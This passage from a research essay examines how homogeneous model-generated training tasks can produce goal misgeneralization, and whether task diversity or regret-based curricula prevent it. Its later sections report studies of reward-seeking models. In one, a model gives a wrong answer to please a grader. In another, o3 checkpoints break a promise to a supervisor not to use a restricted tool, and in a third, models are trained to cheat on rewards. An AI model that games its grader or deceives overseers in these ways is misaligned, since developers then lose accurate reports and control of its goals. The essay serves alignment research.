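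A student project at Stanford, *CS224R Final Report*, varied the homogeneity of the tasks more directly. One part of the system set number problems for another to solve, and received a bonus for making them diverse. With a weak bonus, it ended up setting problems of a single difficulty, and the solver's accuracy was 40.5 percent. A bonus 10 to 30 times as large raised accuracy to about 51 percent, but drawing problems uniformly worked just as well. The experiment was small, and it measured the solver's skill rather than its goals. Every problem had the same goal, so the results couldn't reveal whether the solver was pursuing a different one.

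### A test that would tell the explanations apart

An experiment on goals would need to change only the homogeneity of the tasks. For example, a generator might have written a pool of 1,000 bridge tasks and made the finish green in 99 percent of them. A program could copy the pool and, in half of the copied tasks, paint the finish grey and put a green platform on a side branch. The same tasks in the original pool would get a grey platform in the same place, so that the two pools differed only in colour. People would have to check that the reward still depends on reaching the finish, whatever its colour.

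The researchers would then train several agents on each pool and watch what they do in two new layouts. In one, a green platform is on a side branch and a grey finish is straight ahead. In the other, the finish is green but is around a bend.

| What the agent has learned | Green side branch, grey finish ahead | Green finish round a bend |
|---|---|---|
| To seek the finish | Reaches the finish | Reaches the finish |
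| To seek green | Turns off and stops on the green platform | Reaches the finish |
| To drive straight ahead | Reaches the finish | Drives off the edge at the bend |
| To seek the finish, but not how to turn | Reaches the finish | Starts to turn and falls |

A success rate alone would not distinguish the last two agents, so the researchers need to record where each agent goes. They should also test at several points, since the agents in *LOGIGEN* and those of Bao and colleagues changed considerably during training. If green-seeking were common among agents trained on the original pool and rare among agents trained on the repainted one, the homogeneity of the tasks would have caused the wrong goal.

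The same approach would work for customer service. In *LOGIGEN*, training could use a predictable or a varied customer, as before. The test customer would ask for a refund, thank the agent before the refund is in the database, and stay in the conversation. An agent whose goal is to issue the refund would complete it, while one whose goal is to satisfy the customer would say goodbye. An agent acting from habit might repeat a question that used to draw out useful details, and one that lacks the skill would attempt the refund and get it wrong.

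A second test customer could keep complaining after receiving the correct refund. An agent that tries to satisfy the customer might then offer more money than the company's policy allows.

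## What makes generated tasks more varied, and does variety protect the goal?

Developers can make generated tasks more varied by changing the request, the material in the prompt, the generator, or the rule for keeping tasks. More variety protects an agent's goal only if it adds tasks in which pursuing the intended goal and following an incidental feature require different actions. Most of these methods are not designed to find such tasks. Selecting tasks by regret is, but it relies on a correct reward. Varied training may also favour a different wrong goal, pursuing the reward itself.

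### Asking for several answers at once

The simplest remedy changes only the prompt. In Verbalized Sampling, a developer asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, and a program can then use those probabilities to draw one. In the earlier example, preference tuning turned shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent for bridge, staircase and ball tasks into 78, 20 and 2 percent. If the tuned model's list gives all three kinds their original shares, the program's draws restore the original mix. Leaving the draw to a program helps because a model can often describe a spread of answers that it fails to produce when asked for one at a time.

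Lists added variety to the metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected. The models weren't asked for lists, but 132 of the 750 answers included one, mostly from five of the 15 models. Counting every comparison, including those in the lists, raises the effective number of kinds from 1.86 to 6.23. But the lists also repeated each other, with about 610 comparisons of at most 37 kinds, so a developer who sent the same list request a thousand times would probably get many of the same ideas again.

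Rewording the request for novelty did less to vary ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried this, the most common idea appeared less often, but the effective number of ideas barely rose. They argue that prompts can work because the rare ideas already turn up under a plain request. If a model never produced them, only a change to the model could add them. By the same reasoning, a prompt can bring out bridges with a grey finish if the model sometimes writes one.

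The best evidence that such prompts help an agent comes from Yu and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, but the gain was in skill. A generator asked for a different task may well replace the bridge with a kitchen and still put the finish straight ahead. None of these experiments checked whether incidental features, such as the position of the finish, changed along with the ideas.

### Letting a program choose the details

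A developer can have a program make some of the choices instead of the language model. For example, the program can pick a bridge's colour, direction and length at random from lists and put them in the prompt, and the model then writes a task around them. This overrides the model's habits, however strong, for every attribute chosen this way.

A longer list of options can protect the goal less well. Suppose every bridge has a finish and a second platform on a side branch, and the program picks a colour for each at random from a list of ten. An agent that heads for green goes wrong when the branch is green and the finish is not, which happens in 9 percent of the tasks (0.1 × 0.9). With only two colours on the list, it happens in 25 percent. The ten-colour set has more kinds of task, but fewer of its tasks would correct the agent.

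In 81 percent of the ten-colour tasks, nothing is green. These are also distinguishing tasks under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, because an agent that cares only about green has no reason to cross the bridge. They call such tasks "possibly" distinguishing, since a particular agent may still do well in them. For example, an agent that goes to green when it sees it, and to the finish otherwise, would lose nothing. So a developer who wants to break the link with green needs tasks that contain a green platform in the wrong place, not just tasks where the finish is another colour.

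Combinations of attributes matter for the same reason, since a proxy goal depends on two features that go together. He and colleagues covered every pair of their options with 48 environments. But a pair that appears only once makes up 2 percent of that set, and agents in two of the three grid worlds needed about 10 percent.

This remedy only varies attributes that somebody thought to list, such as platform colour, and the features that cause trouble may be ones nobody considered. The model may also mention an attribute in the description but leave it out of the code, as it did in OMNI-EPIC, where the labelled bins were identical grey boxes. A program can catch this omission by searching the code for the value drawn from the list.

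Personas and real documents can supply details that no developer listed. A developer might request a task that a harbour master would set, or include a page from a repair manual in the prompt. The best evidence for using real material comes from Sancaktar and colleagues, who found that random pieces of public code made better seeds than existing exercises.

However, a seed constrains only the details it includes. Using a harbour master and a nurse as seeds might produce a dock and a hospital corridor, but both with a green finish straight ahead. Agent World Model started from real websites and still produced several pet-sitting services.

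### Using several generators

The choice of generator can greatly affect variety. *Habitats* (2026) describes a system in which language models plan and modify objectives for agents to learn. Its developers ran the system in an environment called Card Sandbox with three Google models, keeping everything else the same. They scored the diversity of the agents' behaviour, which is more informative than the diversity of the text. The score was 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, 62 percent higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110 percent higher than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Agents could learn the objectives from all three models, so the extra diversity did not come from impossible objectives.

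*Habitats* attributes the gain to the stronger model's abilities. The two Flash models complicate this explanation, because the one with the higher version number produced less varied objectives. A developer would do better to measure each generator than to assume that a newer one produces more varied tasks. The result also contrasts with that of Wang and colleagues, who found that the mean distance between environments was nearly the same for three generators. They compared the environments' text, which can stay equally varied even when the behaviour it calls for becomes less varied.

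Drawing tasks from several models makes a feature more varied only if the models differ on that feature. If two generators each make the finish green in 99 percent of their bridges, mixing them leaves the share at 99 percent. If the second generator instead does so in 80 percent, an even mix has exceptions in 10.5 percent of tasks. Mixing would dilute habits that belong to one model family, like those that Matthews and Hamilton found in poems, but not the many habits that models share.

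### Removing near-copies

Filters act after the generator has written its tasks. Suppose a filter keeps only 90 of the 990 bridge tasks with a green finish, but keeps all 10 exceptions, in which the green platform is on a side branch. The share of exceptions rises from 1 to 10 percent. The average score of an agent that always seeks green falls from 0.99 to 0.90, which is below the 0.98 of the agent that seeks the real finish but falls off 2 percent of the bridges.

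A filter that compares wording may not do this. If the 990 tasks had 990 different cover stories, all of them might pass. The filter could also remove the exceptions, since a description that differs from a common one in two colour words looks like a duplicate. If it removed nine tenths of both groups, 99 common tasks and one exception would remain, and exceptions would still make up 1 percent of the tasks.

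Comparing the tasks' underlying logic could make the problem worse. The method in *R-Diverse* might treat a bridge with a grey finish and one with a green finish as the same task, because the robot crosses both in the same way. That is sensible for teaching the robot to cross, but it would discard the colour difference, which is the only one worth keeping to protect the goal.

Including an archive of earlier tasks in the prompt has a similar limit, because the generator determines what counts as different from them.

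A developer who knows which tasks are the exceptions can have the agent practise them more often instead of deleting any tasks. If the agent practises each of the 10 exceptions 11 times as often as each common task, the exceptions make up 110 of every 1,100 attempts, which is again 10 percent. The agent might memorise ten tasks that it sees so often, so having more exceptions would be better. The main difficulty, though, is finding the exceptions without knowing in advance that green is the problem.

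### Choosing tasks by regret

Regret can find them without anyone naming the feature. For a policy π in a task θ, it is the gap

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. A policy that seeks green has a regret of 0 in the 990 common bridge tasks and 1 in the 10 exceptions. Training that concentrates on high-regret tasks would therefore concentrate on the exceptions.

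Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this as a game between the agent and an adversary. The adversary chooses the mix of tasks Λ on which the current policy has the highest average regret. Training looks for the policy that does best against this choice:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

This objective is minimax expected regret. They prove in their second theorem that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return on the intended goal is within ε of the best possible on every mix of tasks in the space, including the one the agent meets after training.

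The argument is short:

1. The theorem assumes that the policy can see which task it is in. Some policy therefore does the best possible thing in every task, and its regret is 0 on every mix.
2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
3. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on the mix that suits it least, and so on every other mix.
4. The tasks that it meets after training are one of those mixes.

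This argument does not depend on the share of distinguishing tasks. The green-seeking policy could pass ordinary training because exceptions were rare, but its worst-case regret is 1, so it fails the new criterion by a wide margin. It would fail by the same margin even if only one task in a million were an exception.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out two cases in which the guarantee weakens. If the adversary does not find the worst mix of tasks, the bound loosens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, even the best policy has some regret, and the bound has to allow for that. The guarantee covers every mix of tasks that the adversary could choose, but no others.

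Choosing the tasks with the lowest return is not an adequate substitute for choosing those with the highest regret. A bridge with no way across gives every agent a return of 0, so an adversary that looks for low returns could keep choosing it and neglect the exceptions. The regret on that bridge is 0 because no agent could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against low returns can lead to goal misgeneralization when some tasks offer little return to any policy.

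An agent can have high regret because it lacks skill, even when its goal is right. An agent that seeks the finish but always falls at a bend also has a regret of 1 on bridges with bends. The method trains away both faults without showing which one the agent had.

### Replaying and editing levels

No practical method computes the worst mix exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations in their three grid worlds.

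Prioritized level replay keeps a fixed-size store of levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret. In other rounds it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. Once the agent handles the common levels well, their regret is low and they drop out, while the rare levels it fails stay. If the store holds 100 levels and 1 percent of the generator's levels are distinguishing, 10,000 draws could in principle fill the store with distinguishing levels.

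The second method, ACCEL, adds editing. It makes small random changes to the levels the agent has just trained on and stores the edited versions if their regret is high, so one rare level can produce many variants.

Both methods mostly did what the theorem suggests. In the world with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese when 1 percent of the generator's levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. Editing worked best when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they computed by solving each level. Agents then learned the intended goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to 0.001 percent.

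Replay cannot help if the generator never writes a distinguishing level, because however many levels it writes, there is no exception to store. Editing had the same weakness in the main experiments, because the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, editing prevented the failure even if the generator itself wrote no distinguishing levels.

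This difference matters more for language models than for grid worlds, where a program can generate millions of levels at almost no cost. He and colleagues reported a cost of about four dollars per environment. At that price, a generator whose output contains 0.001 percent exceptions would need about $400,000 to write one. Repainting the finish of an existing bridge and adding a green side platform would cost very little.

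But an edit helps only if it separates the green platform from the finish, and lengthening a bridge never does that, no matter how many times it is repeated. Random edits to a grid world move objects, so they can make this kind of change by accident, but random edits to Python code would mostly break it. If a language model makes the edits instead, as in Dreaming in Code, its habits may make the tasks similar again, and nobody has tested whether it would move the green platform.

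### When regret is hard to estimate

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead estimated regret as the agent's best return so far on a level minus its current average return there. This estimate fails if the agent has never done well on the level, even by luck.

The table applies it to an agent that seeks green, in tasks where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It also gives two other scores that a developer might use. One is learnability, p(1 − p), which Dreaming in Code uses, and the other is the failure rate.

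| Task | Success rate | Learnability | Failure rate | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green finish | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Grey finish, sometimes reached by accident | 2% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Grey finish, never reached | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken task that no agent can solve | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is accurate in the second row and useless in the third. In a maze, an agent that heads for the corner may reach the cheese by chance on the way, so many distinguishing levels fall in the second row. The world with keys and chests was harder because its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests, and an agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. The estimate was then too low, and the adversary did not favour these levels.

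In that world, editing with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training on random levels. Errors in the estimates also seem to have misled editing more than replay, because editing can change levels freely and so follow an error further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries, since they should be better at finding or building rare high-regret tasks. The keys-and-chests result suggests that this will help only if the regret estimates improve too.

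Learnability gives the first two rows the same low score and the third row zero. A generator that looks for parents with a success rate of at least one half, as Dreaming in Code does, would skip the exceptions. Eurekaverse makes a course easier when the robot reaches less than a fifth of the goals, which could also remove an exception. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues note, researchers have not studied whether selecting for learnability or for diversity prevents goal misgeneralization. Such selection could prevent it to the extent that it leads to training on distinguishing tasks.

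Selecting tasks by failure rate picks out the exceptions, but it also picks out broken tasks. If 1 percent of a pool were distinguishing tasks that the agent always fails, and bugs blocked another 14 percent, as one judge found in Agent World Model, only one in 15 of the tasks with the highest failure rate would be useful. A separate solver could show that a task isn't broken by completing it even once, but a solver that also sought green would fail the same tasks as the agent.

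### When the reward is wrong in the rare cases

Selection by regret, like the first theorem, depends on the reward being correct in the exceptions. That is doubtful when the same language model writes both the world and the reward code.

Suppose, as before, that the code wrongly rewards the green platform in 6 of the 10 exceptions. An agent that seeks the real finish then has a measured regret of 1 in those six tasks and close to 0 elsewhere. The adversary would choose those six tasks repeatedly, which would push the agent towards green. Random selection would use them in only 0.6 percent of attempts. Selection by regret can therefore cause a small error in the reward to affect a large part of the training.

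It also shows people which tasks to check. Checking the reward code of 1,000 tasks by hand is slow, but checking the few that the adversary keeps choosing is feasible. If the agent had the wrong goal, the adversary would choose the four exceptions with a correct reward, and if the agent had the right goal, it would choose the six with a faulty one. In either case, a person who read the code could see whether the agent or the reward was at fault. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest researching a different approach, in which training treats the intended goal as uncertain in rare tasks and looks for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty.

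### A goal that fits every task

Variety can break the link between reward and an incidental feature such as the color green, but not the link between reward and whatever produces it. In reinforcement learning, a grader, such as a test program or another model, scores each attempt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

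Training contains no distinguishing tasks for the proxy goal "do what the grader rewards". An agent that pursues this goal well earns the full reward in every task, whatever the colour of the finish, so the first theorem's condition holds however varied the tasks are. Selecting tasks by regret does not help, because regret is computed from the same reward and a perfect reward-seeker has zero regret. Where the reward is faulty, this agent earns more reward than one that pursues the intended goal.

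None of this makes variety harmful. The further claim that variety makes reward-seeking more likely depends on how traits spread in training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small simulated policy. Some actions had an extra trait, but the reward depended only on an action's quality. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action had the trait, it could not spread or decline.

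The paper tests whether the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes such changes in language models. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average is

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the reward and w̄ is the average reward. Suppose that 10 percent of an agent's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and that these attempts earn 0.7 on average while the others earn 0.5. The covariance is 0.018 and the average reward is 0.52. If attempts become more common in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises by about 3.5 points in one round, to 13.5 percent.

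Variety in the tasks changes the covariance between a habit and reward. If green marks the finish in half the tasks and a dead end in the other half, attempts that head for green earn no more on average than other attempts, and training stops reinforcing the habit. But reasoning about the grader may raise the reward in both halves, in which case training would still reinforce it.

A fixed training budget adds to the effect. Suppose 100,000 training attempts are split evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be practised in 10,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can be practised in all 100,000 either way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the training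 pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

The blog post *Physics of RL* works out a version of this argument in a toy model. In each environment, the expected reward is

p · s + (1 − p) · l

where p is the chance that an attempt involves reward-seeking, s is the average reward of such attempts, and l is the average reward of the rest. Training raises p as long as s is greater than l. But it also raises l, as the agent learns how to do well in that environment without thinking about reward. If l catches up soon enough, the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears while p is still small.

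With many environments, the outcome depends on what carries over from one to another. The post assumes that reward-seeking transfers well and that local skills hardly transfer. Each new environment then adds to the growth of p everywhere but to that of l only in that environment. Above a certain number of environments, which the post calls the critical diversity, reward-seeking dominates. *Physics of RL* reports that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher the critical diversity, and that the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 different environments showed the same pattern.

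The argument depends mostly on those assumptions. The post describes several of them as unrealistic, including the division of all attempts into two kinds. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. If general skills such as planning transfer as well as reward-seeking does, l would rise everywhere too, and diverse training might produce a capable agent with no particular interest in its grader. Another reader suggested that motives tied to one context may make the best strategies there easier to find.

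### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues measure the trait without relying on a model's written reasoning. They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that its grader rewards a certain coding style while the company's leadership wants the opposite style. The other copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare how often each uses the style.

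If the first copy uses it 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the "grader gap" is 50 points. A model that learned only what its grader likes might conclude that users like it too, so its behavior would be ambiguous. Setting the grader against another authority makes the model choose between the two.

They applied the test to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from the early to the late stages, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The late model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but could then finish the task only by using it.

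The measure also reflected tendencies that the researchers already knew the models had. A version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its reward had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

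The rise in reward-seeking in o3 may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it by comparing the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and did not find a rise. Both experiments provide evidence about whether reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but neither varied the diversity of the training tasks, so the claim about variety still rests on theory.

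Whether variety protects the goal in model-written environments may depend a good deal on whether the graders vary as much as the worlds. If one language model writes the success checks for a thousand different worlds, its grading habits are the same in all of them. What an agent learns about those habits in one world would then help it score well in the rest, which is the kind of transfer that favours reward-seeking in the toy model. Adding more worlds with the same style of grader could therefore make the agent pursue green less and the grader's approval more. Checks from several sources might reduce that transfer, but an agent that works out afresh what each grader rewards would still do well. Penalties may not remove this habit either because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, training against bad behaviour may change only what the model believes its grader rewards.
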